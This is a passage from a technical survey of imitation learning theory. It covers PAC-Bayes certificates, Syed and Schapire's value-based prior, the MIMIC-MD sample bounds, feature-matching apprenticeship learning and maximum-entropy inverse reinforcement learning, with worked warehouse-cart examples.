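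Unlike the bounds on the value gap, these certificates concern success at the task and do not compare the robot with its mentor, so they don't show how many demonstrations are needed. The 300 pushing demonstrations took about 90 minutes to record. Good demonstrations help because they produce a prior that the robot has to change only slightly. The method also can't be used when nobody can score the trial runs, which is the usual reason for learning from demonstrations alone.

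A later paper from the same line of research, *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), notes that a good prior over neural network weights is hard to specify, and uses generative models to supply one. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) uses the bound to calculate certificates for agents that learn from reward in simulated walking and running tasks. For the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, the certificates became informative within 100,000 training steps and mostly tightened as the policy improved. The method keeps moving the prior towards the current policy, because otherwise the divergence grows large enough early on to hinder learning.

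*PAC-DP* (2026) brings the approach back to imitation by adding a PAC-Bayes term to the training objective of diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. According to the review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), robotics researchers now use PAC-Bayes bounds to certify and train policies, but whether a guarantee is meaningful still depends on how the data were generated.

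## A rough reward function as prior knowledge

The cart has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, too many to weight one at a time, so a prior needs a rule that produces the weights. Syed and Schapire derive them from a rough guess at the reward. They build a simplified model of the task and give a policy more weight the better it would score in that model. The apprentice then assumes that the mentor is probably acting sensibly, but not necessarily following the model's best policy.

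The motivating problem was the automated agent that answers a company's customer service calls. A program called a dialogue manager decides which question to ask next, what to do after misunderstanding the caller, and when to hand over to a person. Reinforcement learning can train such a program, but it needs a reward function, and callers rarely say whether they are satisfied. Designers therefore make up the rewards and often adjust them until the behaviour looks right. Testing a new strategy also takes real calls, because a recording can't show how the caller would have answered a different question. Researchers reduce the number of real calls by building simulated callers that learn to imitate real ones.

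In this use, the caller is the mentor. Nobody knows exactly what callers want, but most want the call to end soon. A designer can express this by giving higher rewards to states near the end of the conversation, without specifying how callers try to reach those states.

### The objective

The rough model, which Syed and Schapire call the modelling MDP, has the same states, actions, horizon and transition probabilities as the task, plus a guessed reward for each state. The apprentice's goal is to estimate the mentor's action probabilities, not to find the best policy in this model. Estimating those probabilities is the strictest of the three targets in the first section.

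Let K_t(s, a) be the number of demonstrations in which the mentor takes action a in state s at step t, and let V(π) be the expected total reward of policy π in the modelling MDP. The apprentice looks for the policy that maximises

Σ K_t(s, a) · log π_t(a | s) + α · V(π),

where the sum runs over all states, actions and steps. The first term is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The number α sets the strength of the second. This is a MAP estimate with a prior weight proportional to exp(αV(π)), so before any demonstration, a policy worth one unit more is e^α times as probable. Policies of equal value have equal weight, however differently they behave.

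The apprentice copies the observed frequencies when α is zero, but when α is very large, it ignores the demonstrations and instead plans in the rough model.

### Optimising one step at a time

The value term makes this objective hard to maximise directly. Written out in full, V(π) is a sum over every possible sequence of states, and the cart has 100⁵⁰ such sequences. A recursion that works backwards from the last step shortens the expression, but it multiplies the policy's probabilities at one step by values that depend on its probabilities at later steps, so the problem can have several local maxima.

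Syed and Schapire avoid the products by changing the policy at one step while holding all the other steps fixed. They do this for each step in turn and repeat the cycle until the objective stops improving. At step t, the probability p(s) of being in state s depends only on earlier choices. The expected reward Q(s, a) that follows action a depends only on later ones. Both are constants during the update, so the value term is a simple weighted sum of the probabilities at step t, with weights

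B(s, a) = α · p(s) · Q(s, a).

Each state is now a separate small problem, which is to maximise the sum of K(a)·log π(a) + B(a)·π(a) over the actions, with probabilities that add up to one. Setting the derivative for each observed action equal to a common number λ gives K(a)/π(a) + B(a) = λ, or

π(a) = K(a) / (λ − B(a)).

The apprentice chooses λ so that the probabilities add up to one. The sum falls steadily as λ rises, so the apprentice can find λ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

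Suppose the mentor was in square 17 at step 30 in four of 40 demonstrations, and went north three times and east once. The apprentice's current policy reaches that square at that step with probability 0.1, going east is worth 5 more than going north in the rough model, and α is 4. The value terms then differ by 4 × 0.1 × 5 = 2. Only the difference matters, so we can set them to 0 for north and 2 for east. We assume the other two directions are worth less than north.

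The condition is 3/λ + 1/(λ − 2) = 1. The left side is 2 at λ = 3 and about 0.3 at λ = 14, so the solution between them is λ = 3 + √3, or about 4.73. The probability of going north is 3/4.73, or about 0.63. With ten times as many demonstrations in the same proportions, the value terms stay the same and the prior has much less effect.

| Demonstrations | North, east | λ | Probabilities without the prior | Probabilities with the prior |
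|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3, 1 | 4.73 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.63, 0.37 |
| 400 | 30, 10 | 40.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.74, 0.26 |

The prior's effect on the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of visits to a state. The random error in the observed frequencies shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. After 40 visits to the square, the prior moves the estimate by 0.01, while the frequency has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A bad guess at the reward therefore does little harm in states that the demonstrations cover well.

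### Actions and states that no demonstration shows

The formula K/(λ − B) gives an unseen action a probability of zero. The apprentice keeps that zero unless the action's value term is larger than λ. In that case, it sets λ to the largest value term, recalculates the probabilities of the observed actions, and gives the remaining probability to the best unseen action.

For example, suppose the value term for going south from square 17 is 6 instead of negative. This exceeds 4.73, so λ becomes 6. North gets 3/6 = 0.5, east gets 1/(6 − 2) = 0.25, and south gets the remaining 0.25, although the mentor never went south. After 400 demonstrations, λ is 40.5 and the probability of south is back to zero, because an action's absence from many demonstrations counts as evidence against it.

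In a state with no demonstrations, the apprentice has no counts to weigh against the value terms, so it takes the best action according to the rough model. The table-keeping apprentice could only guess in such states, so a rough reward can help most there.

The value term also lets a demonstration in one state affect the estimate in another. If the mentor always waits at the far end of an aisle, the apprentice learns to wait there too. Entering the aisle then leads to less reward in the rough model, so the apprentice becomes less likely to enter it.

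Syed and Schapire show that one update takes time of order S²AH + SA·(log A + log n + log(1/precision)), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the cart, the first term is 2 million operations, about as many as it takes to compute the best policy in the rough model. They report that a handful of iterations is enough in practice. They presumably mean full cycles, since the cart needs 50 updates to change every step once.

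### When the transition probabilities are unknown

The value term depends on where each action leads, which the apprentice may not know. Syed and Schapire handle this by treating the environment's random outcomes as if the mentor chose them. When the cart goes east from square 17, it first enters an artificial state, "square 17, going east", and the next "action" is the square where it lands. The transition probabilities are now part of the policy, so the same algorithm estimates them from the demonstrations. This increases the cart's states from 100 to 500 and splits each step into two.

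This makes the apprentice optimistic, because the prior favours combinations of policy and transition probabilities that have high value together. If no demonstration shows a move, the apprentice follows the rule for unseen states and puts all the probability on the most valuable outcome, which could be that the cart goes straight to its goal. A designer would have to rule out impossible moves separately.

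### What the convergence proof covers

Syed and Schapire prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small change to the policy improves the objective to first order. They do not prove that it finds the best policy overall, and it can miss that policy. For example, in a part of the warehouse that no demonstration covers, the cart can enter aisle A for a reward of 1, or aisle B, where opening a door at the next step gives a reward of 3. The apprentice's current policy would open the door with probability 1/4, so aisle B appears to be worth 0.75. The update for the first choice therefore picks aisle A with certainty. The probability of reaching the door is then zero, which makes its value term zero, so raising the probability of opening it in later updates would not improve the objective.

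This trap depends on the order of the updates. If the apprentice had started with the last step and worked backwards, it would already have decided to open the door when it compared the aisles. *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) lists the updates in that order for a later version of the algorithm.

The proof also assumes that every update gives every action a positive probability. The algorithm's solutions often violate this assumption because they usually give unseen actions zero probability.

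There is also no rule for choosing α. Syed and Schapire say only that it should generally be larger for mentors whose policies have higher value. A designer could set aside some demonstrations and choose the α that predicts them best, but this leaves fewer to learn from.

We also lack a bound on the number of demonstrations. The general bound for prior weights requires an apprentice that finds the best-scoring policy and weights that add up to one over a list of policies, and neither condition holds here. For the cart's finite list of deterministic policies, we can still limit how many extra demonstrations a bad reward function makes necessary. Compared with equal weights, weights proportional to exp(αV) raise log(1/w(π*)) by at most α times the gap in value between the best policy and the mentor's under the rough model. With α = 1 and a gap of 5, this adds at most 50 demonstrations to the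 earlier figure of 1,420. The saving can be much larger than this if few policies score as well as the mentor's.

### Experiments in mazes

The main evidence that the prior helps comes from simulated mazes. Each was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, with the start in one corner and a large reward in the opposite one. The agent could move in the four compass directions, with a 30% chance of landing in a random neighbouring cell. Obstacles in 15% of the cells carried penalties averaging two thirds the size of the goal's reward. An episode lasted 90 steps, so a policy that may change at every step has 81,000 entries, one for each cell at each step. A single demonstration fills at most 90 of them.

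The mentor followed an optimal policy that avoided the obstacles. The apprentice's rough model contained the goal but none of the obstacles, so its best policy headed straight for the goal, and the mentor's detours looked good but not optimal in that model.

Syed and Schapire also gave every action a twin with the same effect, which gave many policies the same high value. Without twins, one action in each state was usually much better than the rest, so a prior that favours high value would have singled out one policy. The mentor picked one of the twins at random for each state and always used it.

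The researchers measured how far the apprentice's action probabilities were from the mentor's, averaged over 50 mazes. The value-based prior reduced this error for values of α spanning three orders of magnitude, which makes the lack of a rule for choosing α less worrying. However, the measure counts choosing the wrong twin as an error, even though that choice doesn't reduce the reward. The experiments therefore show that the prior improves imitation of the mentor's actions, but not how much it shrinks the value gap.

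In a second experiment, Syed and Schapire varied the quality of the mentor. They took optimal policies, replaced the action in some states with a random one and added noise to the probabilities. They compared three groups of 50 mentors, whose average values were 89.6%, 80.9% and 72.9% of the optimum. The prior helped less as the mentors got worse, and they claim an improvement only down to about 80%. These mentors made scattered, random mistakes. A mentor that consistently pursued a different goal would be a harder test, because the value term would push the apprentice in the same wrong direction across many states.

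### Two other ways to use the reward

Syed and Schapire compared their prior with a simpler one that they attribute to Price and Boutilier's *A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2003). The simpler prior uses a separate Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for a set of probabilities, for the mentor's actions in each state. In effect, the apprentice adds α imaginary observations to the counts and divides them among the actions that are optimal in the rough model. If east is the only optimal direction and α = 2, counts of three north and one east become three north and three east.

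For some values of α, this prior was more accurate than the value-based one when there were few demonstrations, but it became less accurate as demonstrations accumulated. Syed and Schapire explain that a Dirichlet prior has to single out one policy as the most probable, which skews the estimate if the mentor follows another high-value policy. The weight of the imaginary observations may matter too. It is the same whether east is slightly better or far better than north. It is also the same in every state, so the imaginary observations can outweigh the real ones for a long time in a state that the mentor rarely visits.

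The comparison tests an adaptation of Price and Boutilier's approach. *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes their earlier method, which solves a different problem, where the learner knows its own reward and sees which states the mentor passes through, but not the mentor's actions. In that method, the Dirichlet distributions describe the transition probabilities, and the learner uses the mentor's movements to improve its estimates of each state's value.

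The other rival was a hybrid of reinforcement learning and copying. Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2005) developed it in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data* for telephone systems that book flights. They had 697 recorded dialogues and 70 possible system actions. A policy that always chose the action with the highest estimated future reward almost never did what the recorded systems had done. It therefore led to situations unlike any in the data, where the estimates were unreliable.

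Their remedy is to assume a fixed reward U for any action that leads outside the recorded situations. If an action leads to a recorded situation with probability P and has an estimated reward of Q there, its expected reward is

P·Q + (1 − P)·U = U + P·(Q − U).

Henderson and colleagues approximate P as proportional to C, the estimated probability that the recorded systems would choose the action. The apprentice then picks the action with the largest C·(Q − U). For example, if one action has C = 0.75 and Q = 10, and another has C = 0.25 and Q = 20, their scores are 7.5 and 5 when U = 0, so the apprentice takes the first. When U = 8, the scores are 1.5 and 3, so it takes the second. When U is very low, the apprentice simply copies the action the recorded systems would most likely choose.

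In tests with simulated users, the hybrid scored 37% higher than the best of the original systems. But when Henderson and colleagues varied the influence of the reward, pure copying did best. This suggests that an estimated reward can make an apprentice worse, but the test was narrow. The simulated users came from the same recordings, and both the reward estimates and the copied policy used simple linear models. The hybrid also never ended a call until the researchers added a rule to make it.

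The hybrid method does not assume that the transition probabilities are known, so Syed and Schapire used their own technique for unknown transitions when they compared the two in the mazes. With few demonstrations, the value-based prior was then less accurate than copying without a prior. They suspect that poor estimates of the transition probabilities caused this, which fits the optimism described above. With more demonstrations, the prior helped. They caution that the hybrid method's results in the mazes may not reflect its general usefulness, since Henderson and colleagues may not have designed it for such a task.

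### A test on real telephone calls

Syed later applied the prior to a voice-controlled telephone directory at a large company. A caller gives the name of an employee, and the system asks for details such as whether to ring the office or the mobile phone. The aim was a simulated caller with 13 kinds of action and 112 dialogue states, in calls of at most 10 turns. The guessed reward only penalised long calls.

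The recordings were noisy because the speech recogniser sometimes misheard callers. If a caller said "John Doe" and the system heard "Jane Roe", the caller's next reply made sense only to someone who knew about the error. Syed therefore combined the prior with expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for incomplete data. In each round, the apprentice uses its current policy and the recogniser's error rates to estimate the probability of each true state and action at each turn. It sums these probabilities to get expected counts, which replace K in a cycle of single-step updates.

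Syed trained the models on 315 calls and tested them on 146 others. The table gives the average log-likelihood per call, where higher is better.

| Method | Training calls | Test calls |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcripts | −2.87 | −3.73 |
| EM with the value-based prior | −3.95 | −4.15 |
| EM without a prior | −3.90 | −4.33 |
| Recogniser's output taken as correct | −4.60 | −5.80 |

The prior slightly worsened the fit to the training calls but improved the predictions for new ones, as a useful prior should. The improvement of 0.18 makes a typical test call about 20% more probable under the model and closes 30% of the gap to the model trained on human transcripts. The results for the two EM methods are averages over 50 random starting points, but every run used the same split into training and test calls, so they don't show how much the improvement would vary with a different sample of callers.

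### Later uses of value in cloning

Syed and Schapire left open how many demonstrations a reward function of a given accuracy saves. Several later methods combine demonstrations with an estimate of value, but their guarantees concern other questions.

Doshi-Velez, Wingate and colleagues, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Priors for Reinforcement Learning*, use the same exponential weight when the environment is unknown. For each candidate model of the world, a policy's weight is proportional to the exponential of its value in that model. This lets the apprentice learn about the world from the mentor's behaviour. If a mentor keeps avoiding a short aisle, models in which the aisle is blocked become more probable, because the detour has a high value only in those models. The researchers argue that their sampling method recovers the correct probabilities for models and policies, given the data,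 as the number of computer-drawn samples grows. This guarantee covers the accuracy of the calculation but puts no bound on the number of demonstrations needed, and formally it requires the mentor's episodes to be optimal.

Another approach puts the value inside the log-likelihood, as a weight on each demonstrated action. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) learns values from a mix of good and undesirable demonstrations and then maximises

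Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β) · log π(a | s),

where β controls how strongly the values count. The paper proves that this has the same solution as an older version that uses the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), in place of Q(s, a). Subtracting V(s) multiplies the weights of all actions in a state by the same factor, so it doesn't change the best probabilities there. If a network can't fit every state separately, however, the two versions may differ, because the weights with Q favour accuracy in states of high value.

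Unlike the influence of a prior, the effect of this weighting doesn't shrink as demonstrations accumulate. In square 17, with a difference in value of 5 and β = 10, each observation of east counts e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as much as one of north. Three observations of north and one of east give probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.35, and so do 30 and 10 or 3,000 and 1,000. The apprentice never converges to the mentor's frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25. This helps when some of the demonstrations are bad and the values are right. If the values are wrong, more demonstrations don't correct the error, as they would with Syed and Schapire's prior.

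*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* also proves that the objective for learning the values is convex, so it has no false optima like those that can trap the 2007 algorithm. This result holds for the values themselves but does not extend to the weights of a neural network that represents them.

### Cloning first, reward later

In more recent work, the apprentice often clones the mentor first and then improves through practice with some form of reward. This drops the assumption that no reward is available. It also means the cloned policy must give some probability to every action the apprentice may need to try, because an action with zero probability will never come up when the apprentice practises by following its own policy.

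*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) therefore keeps some probability on actions that the mentor might take but that the demonstrations don't show. It proves that, with a finite number of states, the expected value gap is still at most of order SH²·log n/n, the same rate as for MIMIC-EMP, which copies the observed frequencies.

The paper also gives a limit on how much such a policy can cover. Consider a single choice among A actions, only one of which earns a reward. The mentor nearly always takes that action, but takes one particular other action with probability 1/(2n). About 61% of the time, none of the n demonstrations includes this rare action. An apprentice that may lose only about log n/n in reward can spread only about that much probability over all the unrewarded actions, or about log n/(nA) for each. It can therefore guarantee the rare action at most a fraction of order log n/A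 of the probability the mentor gives it. This fraction is very small when there are many possible actions, unless the apprentice has other knowledge of which actions are plausible.

Demonstrations can reduce exploration when the later feedback consists of judgements about which of two episodes is better. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the apprentice's accumulated uncertainty during practice. One part of the bound is proportional to log(1 + T/(nγ)), where T is the number of rounds of practice, n is the number of demonstrations and γ is the smallest probability with which the demonstrations visit a relevant state. For T = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, this factor is 6.9 after 100 demonstrations, 2.4 after 10,000 and 0.1 after a million. It falls more slowly if some relevant states are rare in the demonstrations. Another part of the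 bound doesn't depend on n, so adding demonstrations never brings the whole bound to zero.

A cloned policy can be used to estimate values. Syed and Schapire mention a 2007 method by Alan Fern and colleagues that assumes a mentor is exponentially more likely to take actions with higher Q. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) uses a similar assumption, called soft optimality, to derive values from a cloned policy. For example, if action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q), then probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 imply a difference in Q of ln 3, or about 1.1. The robot starts its practice with these values instead of learning them from scratch.

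In a simulated task with a can, a cloned policy that used camera images succeeded in 45% of attempts. Practice raised this to 73% after 500,000 steps, while a rival method, IBRL, ended at 3%. In an easier lifting task, both methods went from 60% to 100%. The researchers also tested cloned policies that violate soft optimality, which they made by adding random noise to a deterministic policy. Success dropped when practice began and then recovered. Violating the assumption therefore affected the start of practice more than its result, but an apprentice that has only demonstrations cannot recover through practice.

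For that apprentice, the closest thing to a proved guarantee is in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*. Its algorithm, SPOIL, learns Q directly from the demonstrations and needs no guess at the reward. The paper describes its guarantee as probably the first for this approach. Most other methods that use values first infer a reward function from the demonstrations and then compute Q from it.

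## Known dynamics and reward features

A rough reward function helps in unseen states only if it is a good guess. An apprentice that knows where each action leads can also use that knowledge in those states. In the warehouse with the pit, for example, suppose three of the four directions from an unseen square lead into the pit. The demonstrations never enter the pit, so the apprentice can infer that the mentor would take the fourth direction.

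Such an apprentice can also recover from a wrong turn. If it knows where the mentor usually is a few steps later, it can plan a route there, even if the mentor would have gone another way.

### Copying where possible and planning elsewhere

Rajaraman and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea for deterministic mentors and called it MIMIC-MD, where MD stands for minimum distance. It has four steps:

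1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Copy the mentor's action in every state and step that the first half covers.
3. In the second half, find the episodes that visit a state missing from the first half. From that visit onwards, record how often they are in each state at each step and which action the mentor takes.
4. Choose actions for the missing states so that the apprentice's own frequencies, calculated from the transition probabilities, come as close as possible to the recorded ones.

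The second half is necessary because the first has no data on the states it misses. Suppose the cart is never in square 17 at step 30 in the first half, but it is there in two of the 1,000 episodes in the second half, and both reach the loading bay by step 35. The apprentice then looks for a direction that gets it to the bay on time. It doesn't copy the mentor's turn from those two episodes, because the proof requires frequencies that are independent of the choice of states to copy.

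Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, give a short derivation of the bound. An apprentice that copies the first half can differ from the mentor only after meeting a missing state. By step t, the probability of this is at most of order St/n. The apprentice therefore has to estimate frequencies that add up to only St/n. If the frequencies of S states add up to q, the total error in estimating them from n episodes is at most about √(Sq/n). With q = St/n, this is S√t/n, and adding up the H steps gives

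expected value gap ≤ a constant × SH^1.5/n.

Copying alone has a bound of order SH²/n. With the constants included, 5,800 demonstrations are enough for the cart's average gap of 5. That is fewer than the 6,400 that every method needs in the worst case without the transition probabilities.

The table gives the number of demonstrations needed for an average gap of 5 when the mentor may change its rule at every step and the reward at each step is at most 1. The last column comes from the environment where the cart never leaves its starting square.

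| Steps | Enough for copying, transitions unknown | Enough for MIMIC-MD, transitions known | Necessary in the worst case, transitions known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9,400 | 5,800 | 270 |
| 100 | 37,200 | 16,300 | 550 |
| 200 | 148,000 | 45,900 | 1,090 |

Parameter sharing saves more demonstrations than this. If the mentor is known to use the same rule at every step, 999 demonstrations are enough for 50 steps, even with unknown transitions.

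An apprentice could instead match the mentor's visit frequencies in all states, without copying actions directly. It would then have to estimate frequencies that add up to 1, and its bound is H√(S/n). For the cart, that means 10,000 demonstrations for a gap of 5 and a million for a gap of 0.5, compared with 5,800 and 58,000 for MIMIC-MD. Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that plain matching can't reach the faster rate, because it may choose a different action even where the demonstrations show the mentor's. According to the 2021 paper, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a popular method, corresponds to plain matching. GAIL trains one network to tell the apprentice's behaviour from the mentor's and another to produce behaviour that the first classifies as the mentor's.

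Maximum likelihood doesn't use the transition probabilities either. All deterministic policies that agree with the demonstrations have the same likelihood, and the worst of them has a gap of order SH²/n.

### What known transitions cannot save

Knowing the transitions doesn't help in the environment where the cart stays on its starting square, because no plan can move it. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore get a lower bound of order SH/n, a factor of √H below their upper bound.

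The 2021 paper partly closes this gap. It shows that, with known transitions, imitating a mentor is about as hard as estimating the mentor's value under every possible reward function. It then constructs an environment where that value is hard to estimate. In a warehouse version, a waiting cart reaches a junction with probability 1/n at each step. The mentor turns left or right depending on the step number, and the cart stays in the bay it enters for the rest of the episode. One bay gives a reward of 1 per step, and the apprentice doesn't know which.

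The n demonstrations don't show which way the mentor turns at about 37% of the steps. If coin tosses fixed those turns in advance, the probability of ending up in the left bay is uncertain by about √H/n. Over H steps, the uncertainty in total reward grows to order H^1.5/n. A map of the warehouse doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the missing information is about the mentor. With 50 steps and 300 demonstrations, the uncertainty is only about 0.2 out of a possible 50.

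The power of H in the upper bound is therefore the best possible for tasks with at least three states. With two states, the gap shrinks to order H·log H/n. The best dependence on the number of states, S, is still unknown because the H^1.5/n lower bound has no factor of S. The same paper shows that MIMIC-MD can run in polynomial time, which was unclear from the original form of step 4.

It also finds that knowing the mentor is optimal helps here, though it doesn't in the worst case when the transitions are unknown. In the junction task, suppose the apprentice turns left with probability equal to the share of recorded turns that went left. Averaged over sets of demonstrations, it ends up in each bay as often as the mentor, to within order 1/n. Nobody can beat an optimal mentor, so large gains on some sets can't cancel large losses on others in this average. The gap in this task is then at most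 of order H·log(nH)/n with 99% probability.

Rajaraman and colleagues extend this to any single state and step in any environment, with an algorithm called MIMIC-MIXTURE. It finds the policies that reach the chosen state most and least often, then mixes them to match how often the mentor reaches it. For tasks with three states, an optimal mentor and a reward only at the last step, this gives a gap of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of episode length. But the mixture differs for each target state. A single policy that worked for all states at once would reduce the average gap to order SH/n, but they leave open whether one exists.

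### Matching what the reward depends on

If only a few things affect the reward, the apprentice doesn't need to match the mentor's visits to every state. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, with unknown weights. In driving, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

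Let μ_i(π) be the expected total of feature i over an episode when π acts. The value of the policy is then

J(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + w_kμ_k(π).

An apprentice whose k totals equal the mentor's has the same value as the mentor, whatever the weights are. It can match the totals without visiting the same states or taking the same actions, but it needs the transition probabilities, or a simulator, to compute the totals for a new policy.

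Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the reward weights under which the mentor outperforms all the policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. The apprentice then picks one of these policies at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring its average feature totals close to the mentor's. The algorithm is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. But its guarantee depends only on matching the totals, and the weights it finds may be far from the true ones.

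Abbeel and Ng consider endless tasks in which later rewards count for less. For an episode of H steps, their condition becomes

n ≥ 2k · log(2k/δ) · (H/ε)².

The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, the number of actions or the size of the policy class, and it allows the mentor to choose actions at random. For the cart with 10 features, the bound is about 12,000 demonstrations. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that each feature's average total in the demonstrations is close to its true value. The factor k appears because the algorithm uses the straight-line distance between two lists of k totals, which can be √k times the largest single difference.

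Their experiments needed far fewer demonstrations than the formula gives. One used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, in which 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The features recorded which of 64 square regions the agent was in, and only about a tenth of the regions had a reward. The formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations for a gap of a tenth of the largest possible value at 95% confidence, but the apprentice came close to the mentor after only a few. It needed even fewer when the regions with rewards were known.

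An apprentice that copied the mentor cell by cell and guessed elsewhere needed many more demonstrations. Two others used a single rule for each region. They did better than cell-by-cell copying at first but never reached the mentor's performance, because such rules could not represent the mentor's policy.

In another experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many other cars as possible. One demonstration was enough to roughly reproduce each style. In the collision-seeking style, the driver was colliding 11.7% of the time and the apprentice 13.3%, though the driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the apprentice 32%. The value gap could not be measured because there was no true reward to compare against. The researchers picked each policy by inspecting the candidates.

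If the reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest approximation error. An apprentice can therefore use somewhat incomplete features, but it has no guarantee of low loss if an important one is missing.

### When the apprentice knows which features are good

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the reward weights under which that policy does worst compared with the mentor's. Their algorithm repeatedly shifts weight towards the features on which the apprentice is furthest behind the mentor, then finds the best policy for the new weights.

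This approach reduces the number of demonstrations because it considers the worst single feature instead of the straight-line distance. If the weights add up to at most 1, the value gap can't exceed the largest difference in any one total. It is then enough to estimate every total to within ε/2, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

n ≥ 2 · log(2k/δ) · (H/ε)²,

which is Abbeel and Ng's formula without the leading k.

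| Features | Straight-line distance | Worst single feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 166,000 | 1,660 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 million | 2,120 |

A designer can therefore include many features that might matter without needing many more demonstrations. A stricter target requires far more in both columns, because the numbers grow as 1/ε². Reducing the cart's target from 5 to 0.5 raises the number of demonstrations from 1,200 to 120,000. For a deterministic mentor with one rule for all steps, eliminating policies that disagree with the demonstrations would take about 14,200 demonstrations to reach the same target.

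The game also lets the apprentice do better than the mentor if it knows that no feature is harmful. Suppose the reward depends on progress towards the goal and distance from the shelves, and the mentor's average totals are 30 and 20. A policy with totals of 35 and 26 is better by at least 5 for any non-negative weights that add up to 1. Feature matching would aim for 30 and 20, and so reproduce the mentor's inefficiency.

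If the signs were unknown, this improvement wouldn't be guaranteed, because the reward might penalise distance from the shelves. We can represent this by listing each feature twice, once as it is and once with its sign reversed. Any gain on a feature is then a loss on its reverse, so the apprentice's best strategy is to match the mentor exactly. Even with known signs, the apprentice can't guarantee an improvement if every other policy is worse than the mentor on some feature, because the opponent can put all the weight on that feature.

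The apprentice can use the demonstrations to check that a policy improves on the mentor before acting. With 10 features and 1,200 demonstrations, there is a 95% probability that every feature's average is within 2.5 of the mentor's true total. A policy that exceeds every average by 6 therefore beats the mentor by at least 3.5, provided that the features and signs are right. The value-based prior could also favour good behaviour, but it needed a guess at the reward itself, whereas this check works without knowing the weights.

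### Faster rates for inferred rewards

Many policies can have the same feature totals, so matching the mentor's totals doesn't determine what the apprentice does. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) use the principle of maximum entropy to choose the most random behaviour consistent with the data. They developed the method for driving and navigation, where demonstrations are noisy and imperfect.

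In a later form of this approach, each policy earns a bonus of β times its randomness, measured as entropy. The best policy for a given reward then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q includes future bonuses. The apprentice searches for the weights θ that minimise

J*(θ) − θ · (average feature totals in the demonstrations),

where J*(θ) is the highest value, including the bonus, that any policy can reach under θ. The rate at which J*(θ) changes with each weight is the best policy's total for that feature. At the minimum, unless a limit on the weights gets in the way, those totals equal the averages in the demonstrations.

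Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning, including Syed and Schapire's, shrink only as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They prove that, with enough demonstrations, both the squared error in the reward weights and the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mentor's and the apprentice's episodes shrink as 1/n. The proof requires that different weights lead to different behaviour. A version of the result also holds when no weights reproduce the mentor's behaviour.

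The faster rate comes from the curvature of the objective. The average feature totals have errors of order 1/√n, which tilt the objective slightly without changing its curvature. This moves its minimum by a distance proportional to the tilt. The objective is nearly flat around its original minimum, so a small move away raises it only in proportion to the square of the distance. An error of order 1/√n in the weights therefore raises the objective, which equals β times the divergence up to a constant, by only about 1/n.

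A mentor of this kind chooses at random, so the bound of Foster and colleagues still gives a lost reward of order 1/√n, not 1/n, unless the mentor's choices have no effect on reward. The fast rate matters more if the goal is to reproduce the mentor's behaviour or to reuse the reward in another environment.

When outcomes are deterministic, this method gives the same answer as maximum likelihood over the policies that the candidate rewards produce. When they are random, the two differ on finite data. For any episode, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that

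(loss in the objective above) + (sum of luck terms) = β × (negative log-likelihood of the actions).

Each luck term is the value of the actual next state minus the average value of the possible next states. The average of these terms approaches zero as the number of episodes grows, but it is generally not zero after a hundred episodes.

For example, suppose the left aisle contains a parcel half the time and the right aisle never does, and the only feature is the number of parcels collected. In 100 demonstrations, the mentor goes left 75 times and finds 42 parcels, about one standard deviation more than expected. Maximum likelihood uses only the mentor's choices, so the apprentice goes left with probability 0.75. Feature matching has to reproduce the average of 0.42 parcels per episode, so the apprentice goes left with probability 0.84, overestimating the mentor's preference for the left aisle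 because the mentor was lucky.

Maximum likelihood ignores this luck, but it can be hard to compute because its objective can have several local minima when outcomes are random. The feature-matching objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say it is unclear whether any method of this kind is both statistically optimal and practical to compute, even with few states.

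In deterministic environments, inferring a reward with d features and cloning a policy with d features have the same rate, d/n, so the choice depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler to describe. A mentor's route through a warehouse may be complicated even though it follows from a few preferences about speed and safety. A mentor may also follow a simple rule of thumb that isn't the best policy for any candidate reward.

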